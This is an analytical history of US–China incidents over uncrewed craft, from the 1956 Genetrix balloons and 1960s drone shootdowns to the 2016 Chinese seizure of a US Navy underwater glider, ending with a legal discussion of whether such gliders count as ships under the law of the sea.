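# US–China incidents over uncrewed craft: the 2016 drone seizure, the 2023 balloon and their lessons for autonomous military systems

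## Uncrewed craft and US–China encounters before 2016

In December 2016, near the Philippines, the Chinese navy seized a US Navy underwater glider, a slow uncrewed submersible that records temperature, salinity and similar data. China returned it five days later. In February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed North America, and contacts between the two militaries remained suspended for months. Neither craft carried anyone, and nobody died in either incident. These incidents are the best-known evidence of how the United States and China behave in a crisis when no crew is at risk, but there were earlier cases, as American balloons and drones had been coming down in China since 1956.

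### Terms

An uncrewed craft, often called "unmanned" by officials and in treaties, is a vessel, aircraft or balloon with nobody aboard. A person steers a remotely piloted craft from a distance while it moves. An autonomous system is a craft whose software selects some of its actions without a person approving each one. Many uncrewed craft are neither. A free balloon drifts with the wind, and a drone on a route that technicians loaded before take-off only carries out choices people have already made. The Cold War craft described below drifted, followed a programme or had a distant operator, so they are weak evidence about autonomous systems.

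Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation. In *Wargame of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) distinguishes vertical escalation, in which a government acts more forcefully, from horizontal escalation, in which it widens the area of the dispute. His wargames test whether states retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. In his account, each government reacts to what it perceives the other to have done, and weapons alone do not determine the outcome. An off-ramp is a step or explanation that lets a government end a confrontation without appearing to yield.

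### Zones at sea and in the air

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the water off a coast into zones. The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state is sovereign there, but foreign ships may cross it if their passage is "innocent", which rules out surveying or collecting intelligence. The exclusive economic zone, or EEZ, extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. There the coastal state controls fish, oil and other resources and has jurisdiction over marine scientific research, while other countries keep freedom of navigation and overflight. The high seas begin beyond the EEZ.

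A state has complete sovereignty over the air above its land and territorial sea, and foreign aircraft have no right of innocent passage there. They may fly freely above an EEZ. No treaty fixes the height at which sovereign airspace ends and outer space begins, and an American secretary of state tried to use this gap in 1956.

The United States and China disagree about what the EEZ rules allow a foreign military to do. The United States, which never ratified the convention but treats these parts of it as binding custom, holds that a military survey is not "marine scientific research" and so doesn't need the coastal state's consent. China considers the distinction artificial, since a navy and a university may use the same instruments in the same waters, and holds that gathering military data off another country's coast threatens that country's security. Chinese law requires foreigners to get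 approval first. The treaty never defines marine scientific research, which leaves room for the dispute, but its rules for the territorial sea mention research and surveys separately, which somewhat supports the American reading. Chinese vessels had obstructed US survey ships over this issue several times before 2016.

### A collision with crews aboard: Hainan, 2001

The same disagreement lay behind the most serious crewed incident of the period. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, a propeller aircraft that collects radio and radar signals. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, and China detained its 24 crew members. In *Reconnaissance Flights and Sino-American Relations*, written while the crew were still held, William Burr of the National Security Archive places the aircraft 62 miles off Hainan's coast (Burr, 2001).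 That was outside Chinese airspace but well inside the EEZ, and Beijing argued that a spy flight abused the freedom of overflight there.

Jiang Zemin, then China's president, publicly demanded an apology. George W. Bush, two months into his presidency, offered regret instead. John Culver, a former CIA analyst of East Asia, recounts the exchange in the Atlantic Council's *The balloon drama was a drill* (2023). On 5 April Bush said that he regretted the pilot was missing and that it was time for the Americans to come home. In Culver's view, Jiang could not be seen to back down without a way to save face, and Bush's statement gave him one. The formal resolution came through a letter from the US ambassador on 11 April. In it, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the aircraft's entry into Chinese airspace and landing without verbal clearance, but did not accept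 blame for the collision. Chinese officials could therefore present the letter as an apology while American officials denied that it was one. The crew left after 11 days.

Culver thinks the death and the detention greatly complicated the affair, and that seems right. But the crew also gave the two governments a definite issue to settle, which ended when the Americans flew home. Bush and Jiang met twice in the following nineteen months. Using uncrewed craft may therefore not make a dispute easier to resolve, even if it lowers the pressure to retaliate.

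### The Genetrix balloons, 1956

The earliest case here, Project Genetrix, superficially resembles the 2023 incident with the roles reversed. It was a US Air Force plan to float cameras across the Soviet Union and its allies on high-altitude balloons. The RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research organisation, designed it to make up for a lack of photographs and weather data on the Soviet bloc, according to the US Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the project's origins. China was not the main target, but the prevailing winds would carry balloons over it. The US Department of State's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*, which alerted 41 missions in advance, described a plan for about 2,700 balloons, 2,500 with cameras and 200 with equipment to intercept electronic signals. They would drift east for several days at 40,000 to 80,000 feet,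 and planners expected the greatest concentration to emerge from the communist-held coast of East Asia over the western Pacific, where Air Force crews would recover the equipment.

Balloon launches began from bases in Europe and Turkey in January 1956. Many balloons strayed south, over the Black Sea and the deserts of China, and missed the places the Air Force most wanted to see. The programme stopped after 516 launches. CAFE's *The Ownership of the Upper Air*, a 2023 history published by an American media company, counts 44 camera gondolas recovered in the Pacific. Another count is 46 payloads, the last found in 1958, and only 34 balloons produced useful photographs. Soviet and Chinese forces shot down some of the rest, and others lost height and fell. It is unclear how many came down in China.

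Washington had prepared a cover story that the balloons were gathering weather data for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme due to start in 1957, but the story did not hold for long. In early February the Soviet government protested against a gross violation of its airspace, and China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "provocative acts". At a press conference on 7 February, John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, took twenty questions on the subject. He called ownership of the upper air "a disputable question" and said it was hard to tell where a balloon would go after launch. He conceded that the balloons carried cameras, but said these were for photographing the sky and that it would be "quite accidental" if one caught anything significant on the ground.

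Two days later, as CAFE recounts, the State Department told Moscow that it would seek to avoid launching more balloons that might cross the Soviet Union. It did not apologise, and the promise did not mention China, whose government Washington did not recognise. China benefited anyway, because the same balloons crossed both countries. President Dwight Eisenhower had concluded that the irritation the balloons caused outweighed the intelligence they gathered. When the Air Force proposed a higher-flying successor a few weeks later, it was told that he was "not interested in any more balloons".

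In May 1956 the N.Z. Press Association's *Chinese Exhibition Of U.S. Balloons* carried a report by Reuters' correspondent in Peking (now Beijing) on an exhibition of captured balloons that had drawn 160,000 visitors in three weeks. It was the third in a series on American aggression, after shows on germ warfare and spies. Pictures of the pilots said to have shot the balloons down hung in prominent places. The equipment boxes were labelled in several languages as containing harmless weather information, with a reward offered for handing them in. The guides told visitors that the meteorological instruments filled a very small part of the box and could run for a few hours, while the cameras could run for a week. This was a more careful charge than that of Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, who had insisted that no captured balloon carried weather instruments of any sort. If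 the Chinese guides were right, the cover story was misleading but not wholly false, and finding weather instruments in a box could not establish the purpose of the flight.

Days after the US shot down the Chinese balloon, The Intercept (2023) pointed out that the American story about Genetrix in 1956 matched the one Beijing was now telling. Both governments blamed the wind. But Genetrix was on a quite different scale, with hundreds of flights, and its sponsors knew beforehand that nearly all would cross foreign territory without permission.

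The United States responded very differently to the loss of a crewed aircraft in the same year. In August 1956 Chinese forces shot down a US Navy aircraft off the Chinese coast, killing crew members. The US Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the incident describes a long joint statement by the State and Defense departments on 31 August, which held China responsible and demanded compensation for lives and property. China called the demand "unjustified". Washington formally resubmitted it through the British chargé d'affaires in Peking, and the Navy went on searching for survivors until 13 September. The legal position, as well as the deaths, helps explain the contrast, because the United States could at least argue a case over an aircraft lost off the coast but had none over balloons that came down on Chinese soil.

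### Drones over China, 1964 to 1971

The United States became interested in reconnaissance drones because it feared that a pilot would be captured. In September 1959 two Air Force officers discussed the risk that the pilot of a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, might fall into Soviet hands, and they informally contacted a manufacturer of target drones. The company proposed a reconnaissance drone in mid-April 1960. About two weeks later a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and the Soviet Union put its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial. The affair wrecked a summit in Paris and led to the first contract for the drone project. The first designs struggled to win funding against faster aircraft and satellites, but a cheap conversion of the Ryan Firebee, a jet-powered target drone, survived. The Air Force eventually called it Lightning Bug. A transport aircraft released it in flight, and it came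 down by parachute after the mission. So the US government chose drones for these missions partly because it expected their loss to do little political damage, and the quiet that followed such losses was partly planned.

Reconnaissance flights over China began on 20 August 1964, targeting its air defences and nuclear programme. The drones carried the markings of Nationalist China, the rival government on Taiwan, to hide their origin. The first seven missions brought back only two reels of film, and several drones were lost.

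On 15 November 1964 China shot down a US pilotless aircraft and announced it. The *New York Times* reported the news on its front page, quoting American officials who said they were "baffled" by the charge. Five days after the loss, the State Department decided not to comment. The catalogue entry for the US Department of State's *Telegram Regarding Pilotless Aircraft* (1964) records that decision and little else. By then a journalist had exposed the programme, but even that drew little attention.

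It later emerged that the November flight was a deliberate attempt to make Chinese air defences react so that American listeners could study how they worked. *Beijing Model 147B*, an aviation enthusiast's web page on a drone wreck in Beijing, cites a history of the drone programme as saying that 16 to 20 fighters attacked the aircraft. Few commanders would send a pilot on such a mission. The flight is an early case of moral hazard, which here means the tendency to take more risks with a craft, or against one, because no lives are at stake. China also took a risk by attacking the drone, but a smaller one than if it had fired on an American pilot.

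Other losses followed on 2 January, 31 March and 3 April 1965, and the Chinese authorities displayed wreckage in Beijing that April. According to a sign at the city's military museum, translated by a Chinese student for the same web page, 17 American uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft were shot down between August 1964 and the end of 1969. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried Radio Peking's announcement of one of these shootdowns, over Yunnan province on 20 January 1968. The party's Military Commission commended the air force unit in an order of the day and warned that the Americans would keep sending planes. The Chinese leadership publicized the shootdowns as victories but did not treat the drone flights as a reason to strike back at American forces elsewhere.

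The total of 17 needs some caution because it is China's own count of its successes, and at least one success it claimed just after that period seems not to have been one. On 10 February 1970, a US Navy drone on its way to North Vietnam stopped responding properly to its operators, who were flying nearby in a control aircraft. When it ran out of fuel, they released its parachute and it drifted down onto Hainan. A Chinese naval air defence unit claimed to have shot it down and held a celebration with revolutionary songs.

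Burr's documents show that before the loss, the State Department had asked the Pentagon to avoid any incident off the Chinese coast. American and Chinese diplomats were then holding talks in Warsaw, their main channel while the two countries had no formal relations. Nine days after the drone came down, State Department officials still did not know what had happened to it. One of them, Harry Thayer, guessed that Beijing would not make it a major issue with another round of talks so close. If China did complain, he advised, the United States should neither acknowledge the flight nor apologise, because an apology would lead to explanations and then to Chinese demands to end such flights. China never raised it. Both governments seem to have wanted the talks more than an argument, and with no prisoner on Hainan, neither had to explain itself to the other. They could not stay silent thirty-one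 years later, when 24 Americans were on the island.

The D-21, a more ambitious drone built to cruise at more than three times the speed of sound and steer itself by the stars, did no better. It flew four missions against China between November 1969 and March 1971. On the first, its guidance failed and it flew on across China until it ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia. Two more completed the route, but their film was lost at sea. The fourth disappeared over a heavily defended part of China. The United States had continued its drone flights through seven years of losses, but ended them altogether because of preparations for Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing.

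### What the secrecy hides

The public record establishes only that China repeatedly destroyed American drones over its own territory, loudly publicized doing so, and met with no known American reprisal. The reason for this apparent restraint is less clear. One possible explanation is that the drones had no crew. Another is that Washington could not complain about losing a craft whose flight it refused to admit, in airspace it had no right to enter. Lin-Greenberg connects the two explanations, arguing that a government can disavow a lost drone more easily because there is no dead or captured airman for the public to ask about.

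One group of crewed flights suggests that deniability explains much of the American restraint after losses. In the same years, pilots from Taiwan flew U-2s over China for the CIA, and China shot down five of them, also without any known American reprisal. The pilots were not American, so this is an imperfect test, but it shows that restraint did not depend on the aircraft being uncrewed. The loss of an American crew could change policy quickly. When North Korea shot down a US EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft in April 1969, killing everyone aboard, Nixon briefly halted flights in the region. American planners then moved the closest permitted approach to China from 20 miles to 50, as Burr's documents show.

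Secrecy also makes shootdown counts unreliable. Early Lightning Bugs failed so often on their own that a wreck in a Chinese field is poor evidence of a shootdown, and Chinese units had good reason to claim one. The American documents reveal much more about what officials advised each other to say than about what presidents considered doing. The Chinese evidence is mostly broadcasts, exhibitions and a museum sign, all made for the public, so it doesn't show whether leaders in Beijing ever debated a stronger response. Even the crewed flights remain partly secret. Burr notes that when the CIA declassified its internal history of the U-2 in 1998, it cut most of the section on overflights of China.

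## December 2016: China takes a US Navy underwater glider

In December 2016, Chinese sailors took a US Navy underwater glider off the Philippines, a few hundred yards from the American ship that had come to collect it. Washington publicly demanded it back the next day, and both governments had to explain their actions. The drones that China brought down in the 1960s, by contrast, were flying over Chinese territory, and the US government would not admit to flying them.

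### The seizure

On 15 December the USNS Bowditch, a US Navy survey ship with a civilian crew, stopped about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines to pick up two underwater gliders. A Chinese navy submarine rescue ship had been shadowing the Bowditch. Around noon local time one of the gliders surfaced and transmitted its position, according to a defence official in The Hill's *China seizes unmanned US Navy underwater vehicle*. The Chinese ship then lowered a small boat, whose crew pulled the glider out of the water while the Americans were retrieving the other one. The whole incident took place within a 500-yard area, according to the Pentagon's account in Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*.

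The Bowditch's crew radioed that the glider was American and asked for it back, but the Chinese crew ignored the request. An official cited in CNN's *Pentagon demands China return US underwater drone* (2016) said the call got no answer, while the official cited in The Hill said the Chinese crew confirmed receiving the message and then sailed away. Neither side fired a shot, and as the Chinese crew left, they radioed that they were "returning to normal operations".

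The glider was a finned metal tube, five to ten feet long depending on the report. It cost about $150,000 and used mostly off-the-shelf technology, a Pentagon spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tells China* (2016). It had just finished a survey route that its operators had programmed in advance. Like the Lightning Bugs, it was therefore uncrewed but not autonomous.

Some first-day reports don't match the later ones. An official told CNN that the Bowditch was about 100 miles from Subic Bay. In The New York Times' *U.S. Demands Return of Drone Seized by Chinese Warship* (2016), an official said the crew discovered the glider was missing when they tried to retrieve it. That would have helped China's case a little, since an unwatched glider is easier to describe as a stray object. But the Pentagon's spokesman described the boat and the radio exchange on the record the same day, and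 in later American accounts the crew watched the seizure.

### From protest to handover

The State Department delivered a formal protest around noon on Friday 16 December, apparently in Beijing and Manila time, which is 13 hours ahead of Washington in December, so about a day after the seizure. The New York Times' *Muted U.S. Response to China's Seizure of Drone Worries Asian Allies* (2016) recounts that the Obama administration had discussed the matter at the National Security Council and hoped to settle it quietly, but CNN broadcast the news. That Friday in Washington, Pentagon press secretary Peter Cook publicly called on China to return the glider immediately, describing it as a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning one that other states may not seize. His colleague Jeff Davis told reporters that the glider was clearly marked as American and that the United States would like this never to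 happen again.

On Saturday the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper with ties to the Communist Party, quoted an unnamed Chinese military official who expected a smooth resolution. A few hours later the foreign ministry said the two countries were handling the issue through military channels, according to RSIS's *China says 'appropriately' handling seizure of US navy drone* (2016). Late that evening in Beijing, the defence ministry announced that China would return the glider. Within hours the Pentagon said it had "secured an understanding" through direct engagement with the Chinese authorities. Neither government gave a date. Two American defence officials told Perlez and Rosenberg (2016) of the New York Times that the two sides were still working out where, when and how China would return it.

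At midday on Tuesday, 20 December, the Chinese ship that had taken the glider, number 510, returned it to the destroyer USS Mustin near the site of the seizure. It was then about 11 p.m. on Monday in Washington, so Cook's Pentagon statement on the return (2016) dates the handover to 19 December, while the Chinese defence ministry and Buckley (2016), in *Chinese Navy Returns Seized Underwater Drone to U.S.*, date it to the 20th. China had held the glider for almost exactly five days.

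Cook still called the seizure unlawful. He said the United States would keep investigating and would raise anything further with China in diplomatic talks and under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, through which the two militaries regularly discuss safety at sea. In Beijing, foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying called the Pentagon's criticism "unreasonable" but praised the military channels. She said they worked relatively smoothly, which helped to prevent miscalculation (Zhang, 2016, *US criticism of drone retrieval 'unreasonable'*).

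### The Chinese account

Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016) summarises Saturday's announcement by Yang Yujun, the defence ministry's spokesman. Yang said that a Chinese naval lifeboat had found an unidentified device and examined it in case it endangered passing ships. It turned out to be an American underwater drone, so China had decided to hand it over. He also complained that the US military had long carried out close-in reconnaissance and surveys in Chinese waters, demanded that it stop and promised "necessary measures" in response. This complaint is hard to square with the safety explanation, because American surveillance was irrelevant if the sailors were only checking a hazard to shipping.

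Yang also accused the United States of "hyping up" the incident, according to the English version of his remarks in Reuters' *China to Return Seized U.S. Drone* (2016). He called this inappropriate and unhelpful to a smooth resolution, and expressed regret only about the publicity.

*Trump's drone tweet 'inaccurate'* (Zhang, 2016) quotes a comparison Hua made on Monday to defend the safety explanation. She said that someone who finds a thing in the street has to examine it and check who is claiming it before giving it back. But the glider carried American markings, the rescue ship had been following the Bowditch, and the Americans were a few hundred yards away, asking for the glider back. The sailors in the small boat may not have known what they were lifting. Safety might explain why China picked the glider up, but it cannot explain why China kept it, since the Americans had told the officers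 whose it was before the ship left.

China's explanation still gave it a way to end the dispute. If its navy had taken the glider to identify it, China could return it once that was done, without conceding that the seizure was wrong or that American pressure had succeeded. American officials rejected the explanation but did not require China to withdraw it before they took the glider back. This was possible because the glider had no crew. China could not plausibly have given the same explanation for holding the EP-3 and the 24 people aboard in 2001.

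### Trump's tweets

On Saturday morning, American time, President-elect Donald Trump, about five weeks from taking office, accused China on Twitter of stealing a Navy research drone and ripping it out of the water in an "unpresidented act". He then posted the message again with the spelling corrected. Eleven hours later, after both governments had announced that the glider would be returned, he wrote that the United States should tell China "we don't want the drone they stole back" and let China keep it. The 11-hour gap is based on the times in the footnotes to *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone in the South China Sea* (2017), a law journal's note on the case.

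Trump's second tweet undercut the Pentagon's demand, but there is no sign that it affected the outcome. American and Chinese officers kept arranging the handover, and the Navy got its glider back. When a reporter asked Hua whether China would stay restrained about such tweets once Trump took office, she said it paid attention to "the government's action".

William Yale, who surveyed the Chinese commentary for The Navalist's *Uncharted Waters*, found that Trump was "hardly mentioned". That seems right for the military commentators who make up most of Yale's evidence, but less so for the state newspapers. Hong Kong Free Press (2016) reported on their editorials of Monday 19 December. China Daily, the state's English-language paper, considered the first tweet "more dangerous than funny" because it misrepresented what had happened, and the Global Times wrote that Trump had no sense of how to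 lead a superpower. A commentator in the overseas edition of the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, found his psychology hard to understand, according to China-US Focus (2016). In the passages quoted, these writers focused on Trump's temperament and did not discuss his suggestion that China keep the glider.

### Whether publicity mattered

Yang's complaint about hyping implies that Washington's publicity hindered a settlement already under discussion. The Obama administration had also preferred to avoid publicity. But the defence ministry announced the return within a day of the Pentagon's public demand, which might suggest that the demand forced China to act.

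The order of events is only modest evidence of why China returned the glider. The formal protest seems to have reached China about half a day before the story broke. By Saturday, apparently before Trump had tweeted anything, a Chinese military source was predicting a smooth resolution. So the return was probably expected early, without any involvement from Trump. But the public record does not show what Beijing had decided by Friday night, and both governments had reasons to tell the story as they did. Chinese officials did not want to appear to have yielded, and the Pentagon wanted credit for its protest.

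China publicly agreed to return the glider about halfway through the five days, and officials spent the remaining time arranging when and where. There is no evidence that publicity lengthened this stage, though it's hard to see what such evidence would look like. Publicity probably made little difference to the timing.

President Obama's response drew criticism once the seizure became public. Diplomats and analysts across Asia told The New York Times that they were perplexed by the lack of a stronger response, and some pointed out that Washington had not even sent a destroyer to the spot. Douglas Paal of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought that allies would see a further loss of American authority in the region. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, blamed a lack of American leadership. The administration was "glad" to have the glider back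 and put the matter behind it, according to a US defence official quoted in Lawfare's *Water Wars*. It might have done so without the criticism if CNN had not found out about the seizure.

### Earlier harassment of American survey ships

Chinese ships had confronted the Bowditch before. In March 2001, according to Jeff Smith's *China's Drone Grab and the Dangers of 'Strategic Ambiguity'* (The Diplomat, 2016), a Chinese frigate passed within 100 yards of the ship and pointed its fire-control radar, which aims weapons, at it. The United States sent an armed escort. In September 2002, Chinese patrol aircraft flew low over the Bowditch and demanded that it leave China's EEZ. Fishing vessels bumped and damaged it the following year. Yale adds that Chinese fishing boats snagged its towed sonar equipment in the 2002 encounter, and suspects that their crews belonged to China's maritime militia, a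 force of civilian boats that works with the navy.

The most serious of these encounters took place in March 2009, about 75 miles off Hainan, where another American surveillance ship, the Impeccable, was towing sonar for detecting submarines. Five Chinese vessels surrounded the ship, and Perlez and Rosenberg report that the vessels came as close as 25 feet. Chinese crews have also tried to catch American sonar gear with grappling hooks, according to Smith.

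In several of these cases, as in 2016, the Chinese crews were going after equipment. But the sonar was attached to a crewed ship, and they had to manoeuvre dangerously close to reach it. A few sailors in a small boat could lift out a free-floating glider without touching the Bowditch or threatening anyone on it. This looks like moral hazard, because the glider was easier and safer to take than a crewed vessel or anything attached to one.

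Other differences complicate the comparison. Fishermen and civilian agencies had done much of the earlier harassment, whereas China's navy acted openly in 2016. Most of the earlier encounters were also inside China's exclusive economic zone (EEZ). The glider was in the Philippines' EEZ and even outside the nine-dash line, which Chinese maps use to mark a claim to most of the South China Sea.

The American response was milder than in March 2001, when the frigate had threatened a crew with its radar. Collin Koh, a naval analyst in Singapore, linked the milder response to the type of craft, as quoted in *Outrage Aside, U.S. Has Few Reasons to Escalate China Drone Spat* (Tweed and Shi, 2016). He said the "good thing" about the glider was that it was unmanned, and that the United States understood that such devices "are meant to be lost".

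### Who ordered the seizure, and why

A week after the seizure, the Pentagon was still trying to establish whether the sailors on the spot or senior officials in Beijing had decided to take the glider. On 22 December a reporter asked Hua whether the seizure had been a misjudgment or an order from higher up. According to The Maritime Executive's *China Downplays S. China Sea Drone Incident*, she replied that this was "over-reading" a simple matter and repeated the story about the unidentified object.

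Many commentators linked the seizure to Taiwan. On 2 December Trump had spoken by phone with Tsai Ing-wen, Taiwan's president, the first such contact since 1979. He later said he did not feel "bound by a one-China policy", under which Washington recognises Beijing and keeps only unofficial ties with Taiwan. Yue Gang, a retired Chinese colonel, said in Spokane Public Radio's *In China's Drone Seizure And Return, A Strategic Message To U.S.* (2016) that China was "hitting back, militarily but indirectly". Qiao Liang, a Chinese air force general and commentator, also called the seizure a signal about the phone call.

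The timing fits a signal to Trump, and several analysts saw a pattern of China testing each new American president. The EP-3 collision came soon after George W. Bush took office, and the Impeccable incident came soon after Obama did. But confrontations also occurred in 2002, 2003 and 2013, when no new president was settling in, so a few were likely to fall near an inauguration by chance. Yue and Qiao did not speak for the government, and the official statements never mentioned Taiwan. If the seizure was a signal, it was a poor one, because American officials could not tell whether it was aimed at Trump or was one more step in a long campaign to push the US Navy out of the South China Sea.

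Another possibility is that the Chinese navy wanted to see what was inside the glider. Yang Yi, a retired rear admiral, said it was more than natural for Chinese sailors to take and examine something the Americans had delivered "to our home". In a passage that Yale translates, Yin Zhuo, another retired rear admiral, said that verifying such a device meant finding out what it had recorded and decrypting it. Yin's account is hard to reconcile with the official concern for safe navigation. Hua said she had no information on whether China had taken the glider apart.

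Sam Bateman, a former Australian commodore, was surprised that the Chinese picked up the glider. He told Tweed and Shi that they probably couldn't read its data and might not learn much if they did. Curiosity still seems a plausible motive, because the sailors may not have known beforehand that the data would be of little use. In RSIS's *China returns US drone, but war of words goes on* (2016), the Singapore-based analyst Li Mingjiang suggests that the Chinese navy probably looked at the glider, concluded that it was not much of a threat and so had little reason to keep it.

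A broader motive was to discourage American surveys. Chinese officers worried that gliders could help the United States find Chinese submarines, including those that carry nuclear missiles. This explains why China had disliked the Bowditch's work for 15 years, but not why a Chinese crew seized this particular glider, which was far outside the waters where China usually objected.

In *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone*, the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel (2016) points out that the defence ministry's Chinese text placed the incident in "related waters" of the South China Sea and did not say that China had jurisdiction there. He concludes that the seizure was a political act and not an attempt to enforce China's view of the law, but he doubts that anyone can yet say whose act it was. The drone's quick and fairly amicable return suggests to him that the seizure may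 not have been approved, "at least at the highest levels".

The glider's quick return is weak evidence that China's leaders had not approved the seizure. Leaders who had approved it could have returned the glider just as quickly once they had made their point, and Li thinks they probably felt they had. The glider was also cheap and common, so it was easy to give up no matter who had ordered its capture. Even if nobody in Beijing approved the seizure, it was not an innocent mistake, since the ship's officers sailed off with the glider after hearing the American radio calls.

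Yale reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that senior civilian and military leaders consciously decided to seize the glider and that China meant to do so again. It bases this on what Chinese officers and scholars said afterwards. They described the seizure in the terms that official sources use for other encounters, in which Chinese forces "track and monitor" a foreign craft, "identify and verify" it, then "warn and drive away" the craft. Cao Weidong of the navy's research institute said that the incident set operating standards for similar events. Yin promised that China would track and salvage such devices in future. The Global Times wrote that China would "rather mistakenly capture a thousand than miss a single one".

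This is good evidence that influential people in China approved of the seizure and wanted more like it. It is much weaker evidence of who ordered the seizure, because all of it came after the event. Military commentators would probably have defended the ship's crew whether the order came from the top leadership or from the captain. The formula also doesn't quite fit what happened. According to the Pentagon, the Chinese crew never warned the Bowditch to leave, and left themselves after taking the glider.

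Fravel and Yale may both be partly right. If Chinese commanders already had general instructions to obstruct American surveys, a captain who saw a glider within reach could have assumed those instructions covered taking it, and not asked Beijing. The seizure would then have followed from a deliberate policy without any senior leader approving it, and those leaders would have learned of it at about the time the American protest arrived.

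## The dispute over what the glider was and whether it could be taken

The legality of the seizure depended partly on what kind of object the glider was. The US Navy owned it, but oceanographers use similar gliders to collect the same data. The diplomats who wrote the law of the sea had crewed ships in mind.

### How a glider works

An underwater glider moves by changing its buoyancy instead of using a propeller. A pump shifts a small amount of fluid to make the glider sink or rise, and short wings turn part of that vertical motion into forward motion. The glider travels in a long zigzag, more slowly than a person walks. The pump runs mostly at the top and bottom of each dive, so the batteries last a long time. At the surface, the glider can fix its position by satellite, send its data and receive new instructions. According to White and Roskar, a retired US rear admiral and a colleague at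 an ocean-research consortium, the Naval Oceanographic Office in Mississippi remotely operates a fleet of uncrewed underwater craft that run for months at a time.

During each dive the glider measures temperature, salinity and pressure, which together determine the speed of sound in the water, usually around 1,500 metres per second. In warm seas, each degree of cooling reduces that speed by two to three metres per second, while another 100 metres of depth adds less than two. If the water cools from 28°C at the surface to 18°C at 100 metres, sound travels about 24 metres per second more slowly at the bottom of that layer than at the top. Sound bends towards slower water, so a sonar pulse that leaves a ship horizontally is heading down at about ten degrees when it reaches a depth of 100 metres. Farther out, it can pass beneath a submarine near the surface.

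A naval commander who knows these conditions can work out how deep to lower a sonar or where to hide a submarine. An oceanographer can use the same readings to study currents and the heat stored in the upper ocean. White and Roskar say the gliders' data go into ocean models that governments and companies use around the world.

### Scientific data or a military survey

American officials described the glider's work in several ways. Jeff Davis, the Pentagon spokesman, said it was collecting "unclassified scientific data". An unnamed official told Reuters that it was "lawfully conducting a military survey" (Stewart, 2016, *China seizes U.S. underwater drone in South China Sea*). The Pentagon's written statement combined the two descriptions in the phrase "military oceanographic data". White and Roskar called the gliders "purely scientific instruments" and noted that the manufacturer, Teledyne,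 sells them commercially. But according to Fravel, this one belonged to a Navy programme called the Littoral Battlespace Sensing system, which suggests that the Navy did not buy it mainly for science.

These descriptions are compatible, because scientific data can serve a military purpose. But the wording mattered legally, because Washington justified working in the Philippine EEZ without permission by distinguishing military surveys from scientific research. Davis presumably wanted the glider to sound harmless, but the word "scientific" raised questions about Philippine consent, so the unnamed official's description was legally safer, though less reassuring.

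Chinese officers concentrated on the military uses. Fan Jinfa, a navy captain who taught at China's National Defence University, gave the most detailed account that The Navalist collected. Fan said that temperature, salinity, depth and currents affect how well sonar works, how submarines control their depth and whether they can navigate accurately while hidden. Measurements of the acoustic environment could help the United States search for submarines, guide torpedoes and lay mines. Yin Zhuo, the retired rear admiral, said the data could identify Chinese submarines by their "acoustic fingerprint".

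Fan is right about sonar. Yin's claim is doubtful for this glider, because recording a submarine's noise requires an underwater microphone, and the Pentagon's description mentioned only salinity, temperature and sound speed. China was also developing such craft. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (Schmitt and Goddard, 2017) describes the Haiyan, a Chinese underwater craft that can dive to 1,000 metres, operate for a month and carry sensors for watching submarines.

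### Ship, warship or government property

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea grants rights and immunities to "ships" and "vessels" but defines neither word. In *China’s Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea*, Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), who teach law at the US Naval War College, looked for definitions in other treaties. They cited a treaty on dumping waste at sea, which covers waterborne craft "of any type whatsoever", and the international collision regulations, which cover any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". They concluded that even expendable instruments count as vessels.

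Mark Valencia, an analyst affiliated with China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies, replied in The Diplomat that a glider is obviously not a means of transportation. He assumed that the regulations refer to transporting people, but they don't specify this. Still, he was right that their definition gives the American case little support, since a craft that carries only its own sensors transports little. His objection also weakens Kraska and Pedrozo's separate claim that the Chinese crew broke the collision regulations by closing in on another vessel.

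Schmitt and Goddard mistake the seized device for a wave glider, which floats on the surface, but their legal analysis is the most careful of the group. They argue that each treaty defines a ship for its own purposes. Pollution treaties define ships broadly to limit pollution as far as possible, while the collision regulations deal with navigation on the surface. Neither definition automatically carries over to the law of the sea convention. Article 94 requires every ship to have a qualified master, officers and crew, which suggests that the convention's drafters meant crewed ships. But the drafters also wanted comprehensive rules for the sea, and leaving out large uncrewed craft that do the work of ships would defeat that aim. Schmitt and Goddard thought it too early for a firm conclusion.

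It was easier to decide whether the glider was a warship. Under Article 29, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry its markings. A commissioned officer whose name is on the service list must command it, and its crew must be under military discipline. Kraska and Pedrozo conceded that the glider failed this test because it had no crew. Schmitt and Goddard agreed that uncrewed craft could not be warships under the law at the time.

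In peacetime, however, a government craft doesn't need to be a warship to be immune. Article 32 preserves the immunities of warships and "other government ships operated for non-commercial purposes". Ku (2016), an American law professor, relied on this article in *The Nonexistent Legal Basis for China’s Seizure of the U.S. Navy’s Drone*. He reasoned that the glider would have been immune even in China's territorial sea, and so was certainly immune off the Philippines. Article 96 fits this seizure better, because Article 32 is one of the convention's rules on the territorial sea, while Article 96 gives government ships complete immunity on the high seas and also applies in EEZs. But both articles protect "ships", so an argument based on them still depends on the missing definition.

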